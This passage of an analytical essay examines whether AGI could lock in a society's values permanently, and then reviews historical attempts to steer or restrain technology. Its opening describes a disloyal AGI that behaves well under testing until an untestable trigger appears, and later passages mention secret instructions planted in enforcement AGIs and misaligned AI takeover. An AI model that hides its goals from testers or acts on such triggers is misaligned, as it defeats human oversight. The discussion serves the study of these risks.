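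The institution would also test its AGIs, for instance by simulating a crisis in which one of them could seize power. Testers as capable as the AGI they were testing should notice any clue that would give the simulation away. But testers can't fake some events that an AGI could easily recognise. For example, a disloyal AGI could behave well until it saw the factors of an enormous number that no tester knew how to factorise. The institution would then have to supervise its AGIs whenever something unprecedented happened, or read their intentions directly from their internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues estimate, in a rough calculation with made-up inputs, that having an AGI examine all its own components would take at most a few hundred times as much compute as training it. They think it more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually build AGIs it could understand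 this well.

They call the arguments about storage and defence "solid" and the argument about stable goals somewhat less certain. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they can't list every way goals might drift and rule each one out. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

### Other routes to permanence

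People might keep society on a fixed course without a constitutional AGI. The simplest mechanism in MacAskill's Forethought essay is a very long life, since rulers have always died and handed power to someone with different views. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such a government might be less stable than he suggests. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly about oneself, so each copy would want its own happiness and the copies could end up fighting. Partly for this reason, the researchers would rather rely on purpose-built AGIs.

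Rulers could also design their successors. After AGI, most new minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will be able to choose what those minds want. A dictator might then not need secret police, because the population would sincerely support the regime. The same technology could entrench values without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works that way too. If so, a generation that designed its children to agree with it would end that progress, even if it meant only to raise them well.

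A third possibility is that people edit their own minds. A believer might make their faith immune to evidence, or a party loyalist might make their loyalty irrevocable to prove it to colleagues. Social pressure could make such edits common, and a new preference would be very hard to undo if it came with a wish to keep it.

Other developments would remove sources of disruption. Once scientists have discovered nearly everything useful, no invention will upset the balance of power, and with good enough forecasting, leaders will rarely lose power through blunders. If power is concentrated in one government, no foreign rival can force it to change, and a dictator could ignore critics. If defense had a lasting advantage over attack, several powers could likewise resist pressure from rivals to change.

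Society might stabilise even if nobody tries to preserve particular values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest this could happen if technology stops advancing, humans stop ageing, developers can easily align AGIs with any goal, and AGIs compete equally well whatever their final goals are. The last condition would remove the selection that Hanson and Assadi worry about, since no set of values would have a competitive advantage. Whichever values were powerful at that point could then stay powerful.

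MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, counting all these mechanisms plus extinction and AI takeover. Suppose, for example, that the long-run future will be either excellent or worthless, and an informed observer now gives each outcome a 50% chance. The variance would fall by a third if events before 2100 led the observer to raise the probability of one outcome to about 79%. That would be an extraordinary amount for one century to settle, but the other outcome would still have about a one-in-five chance.

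### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will last another 20, then use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the American founders may have achieved it without knowing, if the United States builds superintelligence first and bases AGI-enforced institutions on their ideas.

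He gives no probabilities for failure, and the result depends entirely on them. The table compares two made-up cases. In one, the chance of failure is 10% in the first term and halves with each later term. In the other, it is 10% in every term.

| Terms completed | Years elapsed | Chance of survival if the risk halves each term | Chance of survival if the risk stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
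| 5 | 310 | 82% | 59% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 81% | 35% |
| 20 | about 10.5 million | 81% | 12% |
| No end | – | 81% | 0% |

In the first case, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever, and nearly all the risk of falling comes in the first century or so. In the second, it is certain to fall eventually, but because the terms keep doubling, it still has a 12% chance of lasting ten million years. So even a regime that will eventually fall can decide most of what matters to anyone.

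Both cases would be hard for the rulers to achieve, because they must keep lowering their yearly risk of losing power. A 10% risk over 10 years is about 1% a year. To keep the risk at 10% per term, they must halve the yearly risk each time the term doubles. To have an 81% chance of never losing power, they must cut it to about a quarter each time. If the yearly risk stayed at 1%, the regime would last about a century on average.

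Finnveden and colleagues give reasons why the risk might fall over time. Rulers can spread out the work of stabilizing society, improve their methods as they learn, and secure their position before deciding what to do with it. Some would want to invest in stability early anyway. If AGI speeds up politics and invention, many wars and upheavals could happen within one human lifetime, and leaders would need a much more stable world just to survive to old age. Once inspectors and enforcement were in place, extending the arrangement might take few extra resources, although Finnveden and colleagues allow that other demands on resources could grow. However, the risk from a fault in the original AGI might not fall at all, because every copy would inherit the fault.

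### Circumstances the founders never imagined

Suppose the founders guarantee every person one vote. A century later people can copy themselves, and a candidate's supporter makes a million copies of himself in the week before an election. The constitutional AGI can rule on whether each copy gets a vote, but it is less clear that the founders chose that ruling, since they had no opinion about the question.

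MacAskill compares consulting the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. But in 1791, less than four years after the convention that drafted the constitution, Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to charter a national bank and Madison argued that it didn't. Founders who store a single AGI would avoid such a disagreement, but only by letting the AGI's interpretation replace their own.

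The original must also learn about the new world before it can judge. To rule on the million voters, it would have to understand what copies are like and how people live with them, and by then it might hold views it would once have rejected. Finnveden and colleagues propose ways to tell such a shift from an ordinary change of mind. One is to ask a less informed copy whether the ruling breaks a rule it never wanted broken. They acknowledge that almost any good decision sounds terrible in a short enough summary. For example, a surgeon from 1700 who heard only that modern doctors cut kidneys out of healthy people would think medicine had gone badly wrong.

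When copies can't agree, the institution could pick an option that is clearly not catastrophic and avoid the subject afterwards. It could train simple AI systems to recognise troubling arguments and keep them away from other AI systems. If that wasn't enough, it could halt philosophy, or all technological progress, to prevent new dilemmas. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because a completely stagnant society could achieve it.

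This answer to the objection suits some founders much better than others. Founders can prevent surprises if they want the world to stay as it is. But if they want science and free debate to continue, cases they never considered will keep arising, and their AGI will have to make more and more of the decisions itself. Founders could instead write a constitution that resists all changes except those made by, say, a democratic vote. That would make the procedure permanent and leave later voters to choose what kind of society they live in.

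Some conflicts would come from the goals themselves. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution meant to stay in power, obey its people, and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the people to want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of these goals.

Faulty reasoning could also ruin the outcome even if the values stayed the same. A vote among copies of an AGI catches random mistakes, but copies that share a weakness will all accept the same bad argument. A civilisation devoted to happiness could convert its resources into machines that it wrongly believed were happy, while still passing every loyalty test. Banning philosophy would make this worse, because philosophers might have found the mistake.

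### Installing the goals

AI companies already write documents of this general kind. Anthropic has one for its model Claude, which it calls a "constitution". In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who helped with Claude's, discusses how to write one. Writing the text is easier than building an AGI that would still follow it after centuries of learning, which the founders of a permanent order would need. Researchers have only begun to test whether training instils values that survive further training.

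The alignment problem is easier for founders who are already dominant, because they have time for slow, thorough checks, but they may need AGI to become dominant in the first place. A country in a close race would be under pressure to use systems it hadn't finished checking, and those systems might then help design the permanent institution. A careful founder would have to win first and then rebuild everything from the beginning, with help from AI systems that might not be aligned.

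In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson doubts that immortality would so easily keep values stable. He is reviewing MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, which argued that AGIs could preserve values because they need never die. Hanson replies that firms, cities and nations are also roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software "consistently rots" even though it doesn't die.

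Hanson's comparison with firms is weak, because firms change partly by replacing their staff, while an institution could run the same AGI forever. It could also reset and test that AGI in ways no firm can use on an employee. The comparison with software is stronger. Old programs usually stop working because the machines and programs around them have changed, even though their own code hasn't, and perfect copying doesn't prevent this. A constitution could also stop working as the world changed, even if its text were preserved perfectly.

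If developers can't align AGI at all, the scheme fails, but the future wouldn't stay open for people to choose. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely that misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world. These systems might lock in goals that no human had chosen.

### Rivals and factions

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks why past emperors couldn't keep their societies as they were. He thinks technology could remove most of the reasons, including death, the arrival of new generations, and the difficulty of monitoring a large country. He is less sure it could end competition between societies, because two governments with complete control over their own people could still attack each other.

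He suggests three ways this might end. The first country to automate science could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead. The great powers could divide the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space could turn out to be easy to defend. If none of these happens, he thinks competition might lead to a predictable future that nobody chose, in which the beings that work hardest and fight best fill the galaxy.

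MacAskill expects the first outcome, or something close to it, because he thinks AI will improve faster than exponentially, which would turn a small lead into a large one. If two countries' capabilities both double every year and one is six months behind, the leader will always be about 1.4 times as capable. If the leader's doubling time falls to one month, the same six-month lead makes it 64 times as capable. Hanson has long been sceptical that one project will suddenly outrun everyone else, and without such a lead he sees no reason to expect one power to impose its values everywhere. A country could still lock in its own constitution, and rivals could jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, but each would need some protection from the others.

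Factions within the ruling group are a different threat. Many past regimes fell because soldiers or security forces joined a coup or refused to stop one. An army of AGIs loyal to the constitution would do neither. But people have to write the constitution and train the army first, and anyone with access during that time could add secret instructions, so the founders would still be at risk from each other.

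Later the danger would come from disagreements among the machines. A single central interpreter of the constitution could settle disputes, but its errors would spread everywhere. Several interpreters might slowly diverge and come into conflict. Distance makes the choice harder, because a colony at the edge of the galaxy would wait about 100,000 years for the centre to answer a question, so it would have to interpret the constitution for itself.

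Aliens are the one rival that no institution on Earth could suppress in advance. Hanson expects Earth's civilisation to face competition from them in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues think first contact is probably billions of years away. "For ever" is therefore an exaggeration, but a billion years is long enough for the argument to matter.

### Does past upheaval predict future upheaval?

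MacAskill's comparison with a roulette wheel shows that a turbulent past is compatible with a settled future, but it doesn't show that society resembles a roulette wheel. The ball settles because friction slows it and nobody keeps pushing it. Predicting whether society will settle requires knowing what has kept it changing and whether that will stop.

Finnveden and colleagues examine four causes of past instability. The first is foreign intervention, which ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. The second is invention, which can change a society's values. Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. The third is coups and revolutions, which have toppled many governments. The fourth is the death of leaders, for which the evidence is mixed. Caplan thinks that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in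 the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that if dictators didn't age, they would stay in power only about four years longer on average.

Sandberg's figure is roughly what we should expect when rulers face several dangers at once, so it is weaker evidence against permanence than it seems. Suppose ageing, coups and invasions each give a dictator a 3% chance of losing power every year. The average reign is then about 11 years. Without ageing it rises to about 17, and without coups either, to about 33. The reign has no limit only if invasions are eliminated too. Curing ageing alone would therefore change little. The case for permanence requires technology to remove nearly every danger, because a single persistent one would be enough to bring back ordinary politics.

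A reader of MacAskill's forum post *Is there anything we can do* argues that values and institutions change largely because technology, the economy and the population change. After a burst of growth driven by AI, all three will slow down, so values and institutions should change more slowly too. This seems plausible, and it would apply even if no one wanted permanence. But the argument doesn't establish how slow the change would become, and a society whose values changed at a tenth of today's speed would still be unrecognisable after ten thousand years.

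There is also a statistical argument that society will eventually become locked in. If society has even a 0.1% chance each year of entering a state it can never leave, the chance of entering one within a thousand years is about 63%. Karnofsky similarly points out that a society that has avoided lock-in so far can still fall into it later, after which it can't get out. But the argument assumes that inescapable states exist, so it isn't evidence that they do.

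Past upheaval is therefore weak evidence against permanence, because every government so far has depended on people, who die and can be disloyal. It is stronger evidence that founders will overlook something. Many rulers wrongly thought they had dealt with every threat, and none could test their arrangements over a million years.

### Whose choice it would be

The engineering does not depend on how many people wrote the constitution. The same methods could preserve democratic elections, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for one religion, or the wishes of a particular group, to use examples from Finnveden and colleagues. They show that whoever controls the institution could probably make a choice permanent, but not that humanity as a whole would control it.

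There is some reason to expect the opposite. The loyal AGIs that protect the institution from coups also replace the soldiers and officials who could have refused to cooperate, so a more secure scheme needs fewer people to agree to it. Longer lives would also give the powerful a selfish reason to keep their power, since they would enjoy the results themselves. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

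Speed could narrow the group further. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. Parliaments and referendums are slower than presidents, so a rushed decision would probably fall to very few people. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to act beforehand, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries.

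A society's values could also become fixed through a series of ordinary budget decisions, without anyone deciding that they should. Sahoo argues that once officials use AGI to allocate resources, the values of that moment become part of its objectives. Revising them later would take human experts, and institutions would have little reason to keep paying those experts when AGI did the daily work better. This argument is a conjecture about incentives.

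A wider group could use the same step-by-step process that might entrench a dictator. In *Forethought's Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that whichever country leads in AI could invite representatives of every nation to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI. If a month wasn't enough, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate. The leading country might also pause AI development for a month and extend the pause if its leaders needed more time. These small steps are easier to agree to than a pause of several decades, but the leading country would have to invite the others when it least needed their consent.

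## The historical record of attempts to steer technology

MacAskill's proposals for a pause and a constitutional convention depend on governments being able to hold back a technology that would make them richer and stronger. Governments have tried this before, with mixed results, and people writing about AI draw opposite lessons from largely the same cases.

### The case that no one is steering

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, because physics limits what works and economic incentives reward whoever builds it. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They therefore profit if talented people believe that resistance is useless,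 which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

Barnett and colleagues start with simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered how to make aluminium by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones. Barnett and colleagues think AI follows the same pattern, since enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained it two years later.

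This is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had lost interest, people would have bought Gray's telephone. It is weaker evidence about whole societies, because Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry and hoped to sell to the same kind of customer, and no government was trying to stop either of them.

Societies that developed without contact are a better test. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years. Both still irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids, used money, and had monarchs, nobles, tax officials and professional soldiers. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and they explain the similar eyes of octopuses and vertebrates the same way.

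Their last evidence is a set of failed bans. In the early nineteenth century Britain made it illegal to export industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but could not stop the growth of Protestantism. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but it spread around the world over the internet.

Barnett and colleagues accept that regulation nearly ended nuclear power in the United States, but they think Americans lost little because coal, gas and dams also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. They infer from these cases that if a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, people may delay it or regulate its use, but someone will develop it.

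Barnett and colleagues expect AI that replaces workers to be such a technology. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only the room they are in, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The same reasoning applies to nearly every job, so a country that allowed only AI tools for human workers would fall behind. They also claim that full automation would be good because it would bring medical cures and great wealth, but they spend only a few sentences on this.

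### Unused wheels and subsidised solar panels

Drago answers them point by point in *Technocalvinism*. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago has a commercial interest in the debate, since he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to work for individual users instead of replacing them.

Drago responds to the Aztec example with the case of the wheel. People in ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys, and the Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long and almost straight. But nobody there used carts. Historians often explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago objects that people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but used them to carry goods on their backs rather than pull carts.

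The wheels show that a useful technology can go unused for centuries after it becomes possible. But they are poor evidence that people can choose, because there is no sign that anyone considered carts and decided against them. Overlooking a technology gives a society no more control over its future than being unable to resist it. Roman concrete, another of Drago's examples, is poor evidence for the same reason, since later builders lost the knowledge of how to make it without meaning to.

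Solar power is a much better example, because governments acted on purpose. Panels were once far too expensive to compete with coal, and governments subsidised them anyway. Their price then fell by a roughly constant fraction, about 20%, each time the total number ever produced doubled. If the first panels cost C, the cost after n doublings is

C × 0.8ⁿ.

After production doubles ten times, an increase of about a thousandfold, a solar panel costs about 11% of its original price. A government that subsidizes the early doublings can therefore make an uncompetitive technology competitive, and then stop paying. Renewables produced roughly a third of the world's electricity in 2024, which is less than the "close to half" that Drago reports but still a large change.

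Whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on policy. Solar power, for example, was not a good substitute until governments made it one. Barnett and colleagues could reply that their rule allows people to steer energy because it has many substitutes, but the rule does not account for the role of policy in creating them.

Drago hopes that developers can do the same for AI by investing in systems that assist people, including very capable tools for narrow problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He wrote in 2025 that such tools were more useful than autonomous agents. That has become less true as agents have become able to complete longer tasks. He also thinks the opportunity is temporary, because people who have lost their incomes to automation can't buy tools to help them compete with it.

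His other examples of steering are the Moon landings and modern AI. The Apollo programme developed technology for which there was no market demand, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. Both show that people can make a technology arrive sooner. Holding one back is harder, because a ban fails if even one capable sponsor defies it.

Drago also complains that nothing could prove the determinists wrong. If people develop a technology, that confirms the rule, and if they don't, the advantage can't have been large enough. For example, Barnett and colleagues call human cloning an apparent counterexample, then explain that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Both points are reasonable, but Barnett and colleagues set no date by which someone should have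 cloned a person, so their prediction can't fail. They could fix this by saying in advance how large an advantage must be and how long a ban may last before it counts against them.

A third work, the blog essay *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts most of the determinist case but rejects the conclusion. It agrees that technology shapes society. Farming with a plough rewards physical strength more than farming with a hoe, for instance, and societies that used hoes tended to be less patriarchal. But it points out that water doesn't always reach the valley. Some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years, and the Amish still live much as they like within a modern economy.

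The essay's other argument is that how a change happens matters even if the change is inevitable. The United States, Canada and India were all going to become independent of Britain sooner or later. Canada did so slowly and peacefully, while in India millions lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. If full automation is equally certain, its speed still determines how long people have to prepare. The blogger also considers the harm of delay, such as the deaths that self-driving cars could have prevented.

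The Amish can do without modern technology partly because they live in a country defended by an army that uses it, which makes them a less encouraging example than they seem.

### Competition as the mechanism

Allan Dafoe, then head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, why such choices tend not to last. He agrees with earlier critics of determinism that a technology gives people new options without forcing them to do anything, but says that military and economic competition then forces them to use it. A society can ignore a new technology until another society uses it to get ahead. It must then adopt the technology or risk losing its resources to societies that already have.

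Dafoe published this theory in 2015 and uses it to explain why scholars disagree so much about determinism. Historians who study one invention find people arguing, changing their minds and following dead ends, so they conclude that people control how technology develops. Those who compare societies over centuries find the same trends everywhere and conclude that people don't. War is rare from day to day, so historians of a single invention mostly miss it, but few societies get through several centuries without one. Governments also anticipate wars and copy their rivals before anyone attacks.

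Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, the country largely closed itself to foreigners and turned away from guns. In his account, the government paid gunsmiths not to work until the Japanese had forgotten how to make firearms. This is an exaggeration, since smiths still made some matchlocks and farmers used them to scare off wild boar. But Japan did stop keeping up with foreign weapons for about two centuries.

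In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in Japan with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to use when they wanted the firing to stop. He promised to return with more ships. Within 15 years the regime had fallen, and its successors sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

The Japanese therefore made a choice that lasted for generations, but foreigners decided when it ended. Dafoe picked this case because it is unusually clear, so it illustrates his theory better than it tests it.

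Dafoe's determinism is more conditional than Mechanize's. Barnett and colleagues think a large enough advantage guarantees that someone will develop a technology. In Dafoe's theory, the advantage matters because rivals can use it against each other. People could therefore hold a technology back for as long as something restrained their rivals, such as a world government, a firm agreement or, as in Japan, isolation by sea. He adds that military competition has declined a good deal in the modern era, though appeals to national security still influence governments.

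Dafoe is cautious about a subtler kind of steering called differential technological development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. For example, someone could have invented the seat belt before the car. To do this deliberately, a planner has to find two technologies that are both within reach, at least one of which nobody else is pursuing, and then predict the long-run effects of each. Anyone who could reliably find such technologies would make a fortune in business, and predicting their effects is even harder. Dafoe still thinks the idea is important, and sees AI safety research as an example of it.

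### Five technologies that people tried to restrain

The table compares the cases that come up most often in this debate.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Means of verification | How long restraint has lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large and immediate | Conventional forces, or the protection of a nuclear-armed ally | Inspectors, satellites and seismic sensors | 56 years since the main treaty took effect, but nine states have the weapons |
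| Nuclear power | Moderate: steady electricity with low carbon emissions | Coal, gas, dams, and now wind and solar | Easy, because power stations are hard to hide | About 30 years without new orders in the United States, from the late 1970s; Germany closed its last plants in 2023 |
| Human cloning | Small and slow to arrive | Ordinary reproduction and fertility treatment | Weak, with no international inspections | 30 years since the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, with no confirmed human clone |
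| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Small once industry had replacements | Other refrigerants and propellants | National reports, checked against air samples | 39 years since the Montreal Protocol |
| Encryption | Large for banks, businesses and private users | Weak encryption, or encryption that governments can read | Almost none, because people can copy software freely | About five years for the US plan to build in government access; most export controls ended by 2000 |

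Governments failed to prevent nuclear weapons but did much better at limiting their spread, so whether their restraint counts as a success depends on its goal. Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as a failure because several countries built them. But in 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Many of the countries that went without, including Germany and Japan, relied on American bombs for protection, so their restraint depended on the United States keeping its arsenal.

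The Montreal Protocol held partly because outsiders could detect violations without the violators' cooperation. In 2018 scientists reported that the air contained more of a banned chemical, CFC-11, than official figures implied. Researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Nobody could monitor the spread of encryption software this way. American officials investigated Phil Zimmermann, who wrote a popular encryption program, for three years without charging him, and by then people all over the world had copies.

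Nuclear power shows how restraint can weaken when the advantage of using a technology grows. In 2024 Microsoft wanted power for data centres and agreed to buy it from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of America's worst nuclear accident, if the owner restarted the reactor.

The table mostly fits the rule that Barnett and colleagues propose. Restraint was most complete for cloning and ozone-depleting chemicals, where people gave up little, and least complete for encryption and nuclear weapons. But most of these cases were chosen by people arguing about determinism to make a point, and five are too few to separate the causes. Encryption offered large advantages and was also nearly impossible to monitor, so we can't tell from its history which of the two made the American government's controls fail. Biological weapons would complicate matters further, because the Soviet Union signed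 a ban on them in 1972 and secretly expanded its programme, while nearly every other country seems to have complied.

Governments stopped companies from making money from ozone-depleting chemicals, so governments can sometimes hold back a profitable technology. But we can't use the historical cases to estimate the probability that they will do so with AI.

Past attempts to steer technology are even weaker evidence about whether such efforts can last for centuries. Suppose a treaty has a 2% chance of collapsing each year. The chance that it lasts 39 years, as the Montreal Protocol has, is 0.98³⁹, or about 45%. The chance that it lasts a thousand years is about one in 600 million. So a treaty that has lasted 39 years might last indefinitely, or it might be almost certain to collapse within a thousand years.

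### The attempt to restrain AI

AI resembles the harder cases because it could give a large military and economic advantage and has no proven substitute. Verification is more promising, at least at first, because developers train the most capable models in huge data centres, using chips that very few companies can make, and inspectors could look for both. But a finished model is a file, and if it leaked, controlling it would be about as hard as controlling encryption software.

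Many Americans would like AI development to slow down. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 US adults, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Democrats were more worried, but 54% of Republicans also thought development was too fast. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

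The pollsters didn't ask what people would give up for a slower pace, so the poll measures the wish to slow down more than support for any policy. The poll also found no obvious leader for such a policy, since 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier AI companies have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Trump has resisted because he fears that China would gain an advantage. This is the pressure that Dafoe describes, but the public seems to feel it less than the president does, since slightly under half of those polled thought competing with China should be a high priority.

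So far AI companies have mostly made voluntary promises. At the end of September, several executives signed an accord after a meeting at the White House. According to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), the accord is "morally binding" and leaves the companies to police themselves.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists as signatories the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the heads of ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list, which remains open to new signatories.

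The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. Its signatories also want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", so they are trying to make the technology safer, not to stop it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised ways to shut their systems down and outside testing "where appropriate". They accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak.

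Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries for something broader, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't require any country to join it.

The US Congress is discussing binding rules for AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article from 4 December 2026 in the publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage. If Congress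 passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, after the year in which the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers.

No one has yet chosen the future of AI through these efforts, or even delayed it. The promises are voluntary, the bills aren't law, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have not agreed on anything comparable. An American law that substantially limited AI development would probably delay it somewhat. To prevent a technology altogether, China would also have to refrain from developing it, and eventually so would everyone else who could afford the computers.

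The lack of restraint so far doesn't show that restraint is impossible, however. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect 25 years after the first bomb, and governments have worried seriously about advanced AI for only a few years. But they may have less time to act on AI than they had with nuclear weapons.

### Controlling a technology and controlling a society

Governments that can't keep a technology out may still control much of its effect on their society. The printing press, which Barnett and colleagues count among the failed bans, is an example. Catholic rulers failed to stop Protestantism in much of northern Europe but succeeded in Spain. From 1558 the Spanish crown threatened unlicensed printers with death, and within a few years the Inquisition had destroyed the small Protestant groups in Seville and Valladolid. Spanish printers kept working, and one published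 *Don Quixote* in 1605.

The Dutch Republic had the same printing presses but used them very differently. Its printers published books for readers all over Europe, including some that other governments had banned. In 1638 a firm in Leiden printed Galileo's last great work, after the Inquisition had forbidden him to publish. The Republic became a centre of religious and scientific dispute, while the other society remained officially Catholic for centuries.

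Guns allow a similar comparison. *Guns and Government* (Morillo 1995) treats sixteenth-century Europe and Japan as a kind of experiment, because both got gunpowder weapons and went through similar military changes. Afterwards, European states kept fighting one another and improving their guns, while in Japan one side won the civil wars, united the country and kept the peace for about 250 years. The weapons alone can't explain such different results, although they did eventually allow foreigners to threaten Japan.

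Control over technology doesn't guarantee control over society either. While the shoguns kept out foreign weapons and most foreign trade, Japanese cities grew and merchants became rich. The shoguns also hadn't planned for many samurai, who ranked at the top of the social order, to fall into debt to merchants, who ranked near the bottom.

Similarly, full automation by AI could be inevitable without determining how people will live afterwards. Barnett himself has estimated a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. According to Drago, Mechanize answers that most people will still prosper because governments already collect large sums in taxes from the rich and spend them on everyone else. But this depends on governments choosing to keep redistributing, and they would have less reason to do so if they stopped depending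 on their citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

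## The historical record of early choices that lasted

Spain and the Dutch Republic both had the printing press but settled into very different religious and political arrangements, some of which outlived the people who made them. This is encouraging for people who hope to choose the future, but only if someone chose those arrangements and they kept doing what those people wanted. Many of the most durable features of society don't meet both conditions.

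### How early luck can last

The Pólya urn, a model from probability theory, shows how an accident can have permanent effects. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red draw makes red more likely on the next draw.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is therefore equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist’s Urn* (Mailler, 2023) proves that after any number n of draws, each of the n + 1 possible numbers of red balls has probability 1/(n + 1). The share of red always settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

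Early draws matter most. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and a blue, and red's expected long-run share rises from a half to two thirds. If the urn already holds 500 balls of each colour, a red draw raises that share by only about 0.05 percentage points. So anyone who wanted a mostly red urn should act at the beginning, though this would only improve their odds. After a red first draw, blue still has a one-in-four chance of ending up in the majority.

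Changing the rule slightly, so that each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, removes the effect of history. The shares then approach half and half, even in an urn that started with a million reds and one blue. Early events have lasting effects in the original urn because its rule reinforces whichever colour is already common.

Mailler also describes a second procedure that produces exactly the same pattern of results. Someone picks a number between 0 and 1 at random, then adds a red ball with that probability every time, ignoring what the urn contains. The early draws have no influence, because the number fixed the outcome before the first one. Someone who saw only the sequence of balls from a single urn could not tell which procedure had produced it. Historians have much the same difficulty, because a practice that gets ahead early and stays ahead may have been lucky or may have been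 better all along.

### Why an inferior technology might win

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this kind of reasoning to technology. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an imaginary island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, so a dog running into the road at the right moment could determine which side the whole island drives on.

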